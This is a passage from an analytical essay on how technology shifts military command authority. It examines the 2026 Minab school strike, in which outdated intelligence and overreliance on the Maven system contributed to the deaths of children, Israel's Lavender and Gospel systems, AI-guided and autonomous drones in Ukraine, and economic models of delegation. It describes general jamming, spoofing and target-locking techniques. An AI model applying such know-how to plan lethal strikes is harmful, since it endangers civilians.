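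The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times reported that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) reported that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

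The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the American military's targeting data, still listed the building as a military site. Its main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. The agency had also concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

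One analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who prepared the strike. The Decoder takes this account from the Los Angeles Times and Torpey takes it from Bloomberg, but the two outlets appear to have carried the same reporting, so it counts as one source. According to that reporting, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

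Officers at CENTCOM used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons.

### The checks before the strike

People could have caught the mistake at several points. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA information against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but The New York Times reported that they sometimes skip this in the first days of a war. A commander can also order target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this review before the opening strikes of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM ordered vetting.

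Senior commanders had received messages with a general warning that the intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to a 7 July CNN report cited in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*. They approved the strikes anyway. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two people familiar with the matter attributed this to "expediency", because the commanders were in a hurry to provide targets for the start of the war.

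Few people had the job of looking for civilians, because the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. The workload was growing as well, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to the possible targets in the weeks before the war.

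Investigators also blame old satellite images, but their age may explain less than it seems to. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the entrances, painted walls and football pitch had appeared. A newer image would have helped, but someone who looked closely at the old ones could have seen that the building was no longer part of a base. Analysts had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database.

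### The death toll and the investigation

Estimates of the death toll have varied since the first week. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed count, from the Minab prosecutor: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. On the prosecutor's list, 73 of the pupils were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. An independent UN fact-finding mission gave a similar total in September, as reported in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

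| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| UN mission, September, citing Iranian officials | More than 150 | About 120 | Geo News |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Torpey |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils | Crust News |

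The prosecutor's figure is probably the best of these. It accounts for each group of victims, and it is lower than Iranian officials' earlier numbers, although the government had no reason to play down the deaths. But nearly all the figures depend on Iranian authorities in some way.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. But by 11 March, a preliminary American military investigation had concluded that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM had used outdated data. A general from outside CENTCOM then led a fuller inquiry and gave the command his findings in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

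The Pentagon had not published the report by mid-October. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By the same account, the report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. The Senate's draft defence bill would withhold much of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he hands over this and other overdue reports, according to the Associated Press (2026).

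Cohen found that by early July CENTCOM had not ordered the third stage of the usual post-strike review, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned in interviews, even though other commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used those findings to avoid a similar mistake. A US official replied that the outside inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

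The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building. It also concluded that the United States had been reckless rather than merely negligent in failing to update the database and confirm the target, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting civilians. The State Department said the report was not credible.

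### Human error or too much trust in software

In the first weeks, most officials who spoke to reporters said AI was not to blame. They told The New York Times that the cause was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Analysts had either missed the changes at the school or failed to record them, whereas software could have compared old and new images or searched the internet.

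History supports them to some extent, because people have made targeting mistakes without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of old maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

Some of the evidence against Maven also has little bearing on Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. But the school was a fixed site, and its database label was wrong before Maven received it.

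The case against the software became stronger in September, when officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to point out old records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir answered that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, though, the company has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

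Palantir has a point, because Maven apparently did what it was designed to do. But if the officials are right, its users thought they had a safeguard that did not exist. This is a form of automation bias, and the same database error is more dangerous when the people approving targets think a computer has already checked for it.

CNN's account, in which commanders ignored warnings about old data, is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which staff wrongly expected the software to give such warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Both accounts can be true only if that platform was separate from Maven or commanders dismissed alerts that their staff never saw. The difference matters because better software would not necessarily stop a commander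 who knowingly takes the risk of overriding a warning to save time.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, and critics warned that the software may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two days later, Bloomberg published officials' account of overreliance on Maven. The warnings at the hearing were general and do not establish what went wrong at Minab.

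Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and blamed the armed forces for neglecting it during two decades of counterterrorism. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

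Human error best explains why the label was wrong, but the speed of the campaign probably helps explain why nobody corrected it before the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace left less time for additional confirmations. The United States largely chose that pace. A Patriot crew has to hurry because a missile is coming towards it, but the United States decided when this war would start, and the school was a fixed site. Commanders did have a reason to strike many places at once on the day, since Iranian forces would begin to disperse and hide after the first explosions, but that doesn't explain why they could not check fixed sites in the weeks before.

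Checking the sites would have been feasible with enough analysts. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare one site with a recent photograph and a public map, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Fifty analysts could do that in one ten-hour day, but the one person left on CENTCOM's civilian harm team would need 50 such days.

The Pentagon probably has the records that could settle much of the argument. They might show whether an alert appeared on the Minab entry, in which system, and who dismissed it, as well as how long each reviewer had the entry open and which images they saw. The number of rejected recommendations would be especially useful, because approval was probably a much weaker check if reviewers rejected two targets from the first day's list than if they rejected 200 and gave reasons. An audit of the other first-day targets could compare the error rate with that of earlier,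 slower campaigns. If old entries caused mistakes about equally often in both, the case against Maven would be much weaker.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described how long they spent on each approval, evidence that is still missing for Minab. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent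 of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Gospel, another Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but produced 100 a day with its new targeting system.

The army rejected Abraham's account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to make sure it meets the legal requirements. The two sides disagree mainly about what officers did in practice, and the public has no records to check either version against. The officers remained anonymous,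 but they described their own work and admitted to things that reflected badly on them, so their testimony deserves considerable weight.

If the officers are right, Lavender's mistakes came from its own inferences about people, while the mistake at Minab came from an old record that people had failed to correct. A reviewer with 20 seconds would be unlikely to catch either kind of mistake.

### Who gained authority

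CENTCOM's senior commanders gained the most obvious power. They had always had the right to approve targets, but with Maven they had many more to approve, and they could attack on a scale that would once have needed far more staff and time. They could also go ahead despite a warning to check again.

It is harder to tell whether the targeting staff gained or lost influence. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, preparing such long lists should have given them more real authority, but the staff at CENTCOM had little time to use it. They too depended on the database, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, some had left part of the checking to Maven. The civilian harm specialists, whose job was to question targets, clearly lost influence.

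The people who maintained the data greatly influenced the result without making any decision about the strike. Somebody had entered the building as part of a naval base, which was correct at the time, and years later that entry carried more weight than the school's own website. The analyst who noted the change in 2019, seven years before the strike, had better information but no way to get it to the officers choosing targets. Admiral Pound could at least question Denning before scattering convoy PQ 17, but the commanders had no such conversation with the analyst before the Minab strike.

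Palantir also gained some influence, because its engineers help decide what a reviewer sees. Before the strike, Maven did not flag the contradictions its users expected it to catch, and afterwards the company added a feature to flag them. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level security clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa. None of this shows that the company chose any target. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is still mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven.

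## Ukraine: jammed links, dispersed command posts and drones that act alone

Maven depends on steady links between satellites, databases and headquarters. In the war that followed Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, each army attacks the other's links every day, so officers have to plan for losing contact. This has changed where they put their headquarters and how much of an attack they leave to a drone's software.

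Drones cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties at the front, according to *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn). Ukraine built an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and is on course to build five to six million in 2026.

### Jamming the drone

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming blocks the commands or blanks the video. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the link to a song. His unit can drown the song out with a louder speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so nobody can follow the first. The unit can also send false commands, which is called spoofing. For a while it told Russian drones to disconnect from their operators and reconnect. The drones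 disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell.

Programmers decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. Some drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where the signal was good. Secret's unit learned to exploit the second response by switching its jammer on and off, which sent the drone back and forth until it ran out of fuel.

The link is also likely to fail near the end of the flight, when a drone drops behind trees or buildings and nears any jammer protecting the target. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, uses Starlink satellite internet, but even this signal can disappear in a steep dive, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment explained in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The pilot may therefore lose control just when the drone needs its last corrections.

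### Finding the headquarters

Headquarters that transmit reveal their positions, as Dönitz's U-boats did. In DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission* (August 2026), two American signal officers who had served with the mission said that an antenna, a cable on the ground or the heat of a generator can bring an attack within minutes. They also said that Ukraine was losing more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month. Local firms make thermal covers for the terminals, whose heat was revealing positions.

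Jan Kallberg, a former US Army researcher, wrote for the think tank CEPA in 2023 that micromanagement was now "punishable by death". He cited a count of six Russian generals, 72 colonels and 176 lieutenant colonels killed in the first 18 months of the war, and said most died when Ukraine found and destroyed their command posts. He gave no breakdown by cause, so the count supports his argument only loosely. He also reported that some Russian regiments were on their third or fourth leadership team.

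Commanders on both sides responded by hiding their command posts. *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts* (Lynch, 2026) recommends placing them in ordinary civilian buildings or underground, and says both methods have worked in Ukraine. Staff can also split one headquarters among several buildings and connect them through commercial networks. Frequent moves help less than armies had hoped, because the enemy is likely to spot even a single truck near the front. One Russian brigade has dug kilometres of tunnels, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Drones and Missiles Made Rear Areas a Myth*.

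Kallberg thinks splitting a headquarters only gives the enemy more targets. Lynch thinks it is worthwhile because a strike on one building then destroys less of the staff, although he concedes that scattered officers coordinate less in person. Lynch has the better argument if every site is well hidden.

Dispersal should leave more decisions to junior leaders, and in electronic warfare it seems to. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, try countermeasures on their own and tell other units what works. Senior officers have changed more slowly. One of the American signal officers said Ukraine had "experienced friction" in moving its senior leaders away from a centralized Soviet-era mindset. The evidence that headquarters went underground is much stronger than the evidence that their commanders gave up particular decisions.

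### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by sending video and receiving commands through a thin glass cable that it unwinds as it flies. It also emits no radio signals that the enemy could use to find it. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a Ukrainian drone specialist told 1619 Education that fibre-optic drones had not replaced radio-controlled ones.

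The cable lets a pilot control the drone until the end of its flight, so the pilot can see a civilian car pull up beside the target and steer away. But the drone has to carry the cable, which limits its range and can snag or break, so the pilot still has to work fairly near the front. By the end of 2025, the journey there had become so dangerous that crews were setting out almost a day before their shifts.

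Satellite internet can keep a drone's pilot out of danger. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that its crew can fly from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. Its pilot is safer than the pilot of a fibre-optic drone, but relies on a radio signal, which a fibre-optic drone does not need.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

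The other way is to make the drone less dependent on the link. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target in the video and marks it. The software then tracks the target from one image to the next and steers the drone until impact, even if the link fails.

CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, ordered a strike after a reconnaissance drone spotted a Russian vehicle. The attack drone took off about 20 kilometres away. Its link was poor, but the software stayed locked on to the vehicle and the drone dived.

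A person chooses the particular vehicle and decides to attack it before the link fails, but nobody can change that decision afterwards. If the vehicle's crew tries to surrender, or an ambulance stops next to it, the drone will still strike. This period is usually short because the software typically takes over for the last several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

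Ukraine has fielded this technology widely, though probably on a minority of its drones. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reported dozens of systems, some on thousands of drones. Even if 50 systems had each been installed on 5,000 drones, they would account for only 250,000 of the four million drones Ukraine built that year. The technology has spread since, and Trench Art dates its large-scale use on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Ukrainian interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to Varenikova (2026).

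The evidence that Ukraine uses AI-guided drones is stronger than the evidence that they perform well. Ukraine's defence ministry says that developers can now automate up to 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a drone, with the operator only picking the target, but that figure doesn't measure how often interceptions succeed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, though most may gain much less. A soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, said in the same article that Russia's simpler choice of fibre-optic cable had proved far more effective.

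It is less clear what the person decides with "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In the ministry's description, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a chosen area. The software then navigates by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, recognises military equipment and locks on, and the drone dives. This account does not mention anyone confirming the choice of vehicle. The regimental analyst who described the Hornet, by contrast, said that the operator makes the final choice of target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet's manufacturer declined to explain its piloting system. If the ministry's description is complete, the person chooses a place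 and a kind of target, and any mistake in identifying the vehicle would be the software's.

Russia has the same incentive. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some of Russia's long-range Geran drones now navigate by stored images of the ground, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. People can still set the destination before launch, so a drone that navigates this way does not necessarily choose its own target.

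### Drones that choose the target

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded.

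The evidence that the drone had no pilot is fairly strong, although most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. The drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six flying that day was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers containing images of the terrain, along with code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage shown to reporters came from drones other than the one that killed the three people.

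Russian operators had chosen a civilian petrol station as the target, and the drone crashed before reaching it, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a target. A pilot might have avoided the wall but, with the same orders, would still have been attacking a petrol station. The software's independence mattered most because nobody could have called the drone back after launch, even if they had seen Bubynets running.

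Ukraine has run similar tests. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that in 2024 ten drones in "Terminator mode" searched an area near Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers without any human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy telling New Scientist, "There is no connection to the drone at all". The drones sent no video either, so the drones themselves left no record of whom they had hit. According to Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026), former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Ukraine's official position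 is that a human must make any decision to strike.

### Delta and the view from the bunker

Senior officers have stayed connected to the fighting despite jamming. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one digital map. Volunteers began building it after 2014, and the army resisted it for years before adopting it widely during the full-scale war. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of its use in a regiment's underground command post. A duty officer saw a Russian soldier running along a tree line and entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map. Three attack drones took off within minutes. When the first one missed, the officer sent the location and video to drone teams from two other units so that they could try.

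This is close to the self-synchronization that the theorists of network-centric warfare wanted, and it is fast. A battalion chief of staff said that artillery used to need at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported a target, and now needs three to five.

But the same map shows the regiment's commander everyone below him. He told the reporters he could now sit in a chair and "see who is where and doing what". One of his duty officers wore three headsets to coordinate units on the ground. Kallberg's 2023 claim that the age of the all-seeing commander with live drone video was over was right about headquarters that stay in the open and transmit, but other commanders have moved underground and kept their screens.

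There is evidence of micromanagement in both armies, though little of it concerns video. In 2025 a senior Ukrainian army source complained that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wanted to control everything down to "the exact location of a trench", according to Eastern Brief's *One Army, Two Generals*. That complaint comes from one anonymous source, speaking during a leadership crisis. Kallberg cites intercepted conversations in which Russian commanders micromanaged subordinates with instructions, threats and swearing.

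Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, writes in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* that a brigade commander can now watch on video events that only a company or platoon commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. But the commander cannot tell from a blue symbol on the screen whether a company's leader has slept in the past 48 hours. McDermott shows why officers in Ukraine would be tempted to interfere, as Predator video tempted American generals. He does not show how often they do, because his detailed example of a headquarters out of touch with its troops comes from 1915.

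Authority can therefore move both up and down in the same attack. In the Khartiia strike, the unit's commander gave the order based on what a reconnaissance drone had shown, and software steered the final dive, so the pilot had less to decide.

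## What decided whether authority moved up or down

In most of the eight cases, as in the Khartiia Brigade's strike, authority moved both up and down, sometimes within the same army and with the same equipment.

| Case and technology | Who gained information | Who gained authority | Human judgment removed or kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Civil War: telegraph | Washington, later Grant | Lincoln in 1862; Grant and Sherman in 1864 | Local commanders still judged the ground and the timing | Jackson escaped in 1862; Grant ran several campaigns as one in 1864 |
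| World Wars: radio | Headquarters, and enemies who listened in | Guderian in 1940; Hitler from 1941; the Admiralty over PQ 17 | U-boat captains kept the attack; PQ 17's escorts lost the decision to scatter | Breakthrough in France; 24 of PQ 17's 35 merchant ships sunk |
| Air defence: radar and computers | Operations rooms and crews | Local controllers in 1940; in practice, Patriot's software in 2003 | Aegis's captain decided to fire; Patriot in automatic mode fired unless somebody stopped it | Most large raids met in 1940; an airliner and two friendly aircraft shot down later |
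| Nuclear weapons: warning systems and coded locks | National leaders | Presidents from 1945; commanders in emergencies from the 1950s; later presidents again | Petrov and B-59's officers kept theirs | No nuclear attack since 1945, but several close calls |
| Vietnam: radio and helicopters | Colonels overhead | Johnson over listed targets; colonels over companies | Pilots still found most targets themselves | No wider war with China, but North Vietnam had time to disperse its fuel |
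| Drone wars: live video | Distant headquarters; in McChrystal's command, junior staff too | Generals in some commands; subordinates in McChrystal's | Some captains lost theirs; McChrystal's subordinates gained some | Meddling and delay in some places; 300 raids a month in another |
| Iran, 2026: Maven | CENTCOM's commanders and staff | Senior commanders; in practice, also whoever kept the data | People still approved targets, but fewer checked for civilians | Over 1,000 targets hit in a day, including a school |
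| Ukraine: jamming, Delta and guided drones | Underground headquarters | Headquarters before the attack; software at the end | Pilots usually choose the target but cannot always call off the dive | Faster strikes that nobody can stop in the last seconds |

Headquarters gained information in all eight cases, but its authority did not always grow. Economists have studied a similar puzzle in companies, where they can compare hundreds of organizations.

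### Asking and knowing

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that the two kinds of technology can have opposite effects on who makes decisions. Easier communication centralizes decisions because subordinates who meet a problem can ask their superiors, while easier access to information decentralizes them because subordinates no longer need to ask.

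Suppose it costs $100 a year to keep a machine operator trained to fix a certain fault, and $10 each time she asks the plant manager instead. Training her saves money if the fault occurs more than 10 times a year. If a new network halves the cost of asking, training saves money only for faults that occur more than 20 times a year, so she handles fewer kinds of fault herself. If a new database halves the cost of training instead, the threshold falls to five times a year.

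To test the idea, the economists used telephone interviews from 2006 with plant managers at about 950 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without head office's permission, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They did not tell the managers that the answers were being scored. The economists combined the scores into one measure of autonomy and matched it with a commercial survey of each firm's technology.

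The study compared firms with and without two technologies. For information technology, it looked mainly at enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts a company's orders, stocks and finances in one database. For communication technology, it looked at leased data networks between sites. After adjusting for size, industry, country and other differences, plant managers had 0.116 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and 0.110 less in firms with networks. Either difference would move a manager in the middle of a ranking of 100 by four or five places. Factory workers also had less autonomy in firms with networks, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

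These are correlations, and firms that already trust their plant managers may buy different software. The economists therefore looked for influences on technology ownership that were unrelated to trust. Firms were more likely to have ERP if they were near Walldorf, the German town where the ERP maker SAP started. They were less likely to have networks where leased lines were expensive, especially in industries that used those lines heavily. The effects had the same direction in this test, but the estimates were about 1.6 and −2.1 standard deviations, more than ten times the original ones. With only 161 firms, the test is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

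The findings suggest why military networks have had no consistent effect on delegation. A factory with both technologies would delegate about as much as before, and a military network usually serves both functions. The effect also depends on who receives the information. In the economists' model, a tool that informs only the superior centralizes decisions because it makes asking the superior more worthwhile. Predator video mostly informed headquarters, while McChrystal's daily conference also informed his subordinates.

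Armies differ from factories in ways that could weaken or reverse these effects. In the model, employees choose when to ask, and the manager knows the answer. A general can interrupt a captain who hasn't asked for help, and may know less than the captain. Many of the same faults recur in a factory every month, while an enemy tries to create problems nobody has rehearsed. Most decisions about hiring or new products can also wait a day, which is often too long in combat.

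### A small model of delegation

Bloom and colleagues mostly set aside disagreements about aims, such as those between Kleist and Guderian. Dessein (2002) makes them central in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. He shows that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for a report and decide himself, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the superior's uncertainty.

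Suppose a general must decide how far a corps should advance today. The right distance is between 0 (stay put) and 1 (the furthest objective), and every value is equally likely. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The corps commander knows the right distance, but he is bolder than the general and would go 0.2 too far if left to himself.

| How they make the decision | Average loss |
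|---|---|
| The general decides without local knowledge | 0.083 |
| The general decides after hearing the corps commander's report | 0.061 |
| The general waits for independent information by wire, and the delay costs 0.03 | 0.051 |
| The corps commander decides freely | 0.040 |
| The corps commander decides, but may not go beyond 0.8 | 0.029 |
| The general gets independent information by wire at once | 0.021 |

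A general without local knowledge does best to choose the middle, 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The corps commander always misses by his bias, *b* = 0.2, so delegating gives a squared error of *b*², or 0.04. The general should therefore delegate, as he should for any bias below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

If the general can learn by wire which half of the range contains the right distance, he picks the middle of that half. The range is now half as wide, so his average squared error falls by three quarters, to 1/48 or about 0.021, and he should take the decision back. But if waiting for the information adds a loss of 0.03, his total loss is 0.051, and he should delegate again.

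The wire helps this much only because its information does not come from the corps commander, who has a reason to exaggerate. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives the standard method for calculating how much a biased report can convey. With a bias of 0.2, the corps commander can credibly report only whether the right distance is below or above 0.1. If the general trusted more precise reports, the corps commander would overstate the distance. The general would order a distance of 0.05 if told "below" and 0.55 if told "above". If the right distance were exactly 0.1, the corps commander would want 0.3, which is equally far from both, so he would gain nothing by lying. With this report, the general's average loss is 0.061, which is worse than if he delegated. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes an exception, in which the report passes through an official whose bias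 runs the other way. For a bold corps commander, that official might be an overcautious chief of staff.

Limits on a subordinate's discretion can improve delegation even without a wire. If the general forbids an advance beyond 0.8, the corps commander still uses his local knowledge on most days, and the average loss falls to 0.029. The general needs only a rough idea of the commander's bias to choose the limit. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a superior who knows only the largest bias a subordinate could have. A rule designed for that bias also protects her against every smaller one. Dessein finds that a veto, by contrast, usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

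### What the model explains

By 1864 Lincoln had a general whose aims he trusted. In the model, *b* had fallen, so he had less to lose by delegating. Hitler's distrust of his generals after 1941 had the opposite effect. His order to Rommel at El Alamein also shows the harm delay can do, because he was answering a report from the day before.

The result about biased reports fits Grant's hesitation over Nashville, because most of what he knew about the ice came from Thomas. Guderian went further and kept his superiors from overhearing his orders. Drone video lets superiors watch a battle without relying on the account of the officer on the ground, though it can still mislead them if it shows only part of the battle.

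In air defence, delay can matter more than any other factor. Dowding could have known as much as his controllers and still have sent up a squadron too late. Jamming in Ukraine cuts the communication link altogether, so a commander must either leave the last part of the attack to a person or machine at the scene or abandon the attack.

Training a subordinate can also reduce a general's losses more than a telegraph can. If the general reduces the corps commander's bias from 0.2 to 0.1, his loss from delegating is only 0.01, compared with 0.021 if he uses the telegraph and decides himself. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) treats gathering information and changing a subordinate's aims as two tools that a superior can combine. Moltke did both, keeping the telegraph and spending years teaching officers to think as he did.

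The calculation assumes that the subordinate knows the right answer, but the commanders at Spicheren and Koh Tang did not know it. If the corps commander's errors added 0.05 to the average loss from delegating, that loss would rise to 0.09, which is higher than the loss when the ignorant general decides.

The model also fits so many cases partly because nobody measured its variables. A historian can explain almost any result by deciding afterward that Lincoln's distrust was high or that delay did little harm. A fair test would estimate trust, delay and information before anyone checked who made the decision.

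### What the model leaves out

The model has only one subordinate, so it cannot deal with coordination. Two commanders might each choose well for their own sector and still leave a gap between them, as Kluck and Bülow did in 1914. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that headquarters does not always have to decide in such cases, contrary to the usual view. When two divisions of a company depend heavily on each other, their managers have good reason to listen to one another. If headquarters decides instead, each manager expects it to impose a compromise and exaggerates his own needs. Decentralization can therefore be better even when coordination matters a lot, provided the managers' aims are close enough.

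General Motors used this approach in the 1920s, when its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas but kept their independence. McChrystal's daily conference did something similar. But Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek also show, in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (2015), that a centralized firm can adapt better to local conditions even when local managers know more and hardly disagree with headquarters. Theory therefore does not settle whether the bridge in Smith's example needs a commander or a good shared map. That depends on how well neighbouring units can talk to each other and how much each would sacrifice for the other.

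The enemy can intercept radio reports and may find the sender, a risk that the model's wire does not carry. If this risk added 0.02 to the expected loss, the expected loss from deciding centrally would be about 0.041, slightly worse than delegating. Dönitz accepted the risk to find convoys, while Nimitz largely avoided it at Midway by explaining his plan in advance.

Political stakes can instead favor central control. Suppose an error is ten times as harmful because it might start a war with China, while the loss from delay stays at 0.03. Delegating then produces a loss of 0.4, compared with about 0.24 for waiting for the wire and deciding centrally. This helps explain why Johnson kept control of targets near Hanoi even though his approvals were slow. With nuclear weapons, delay could also be disastrous, so Eisenhower granted some authority in advance.

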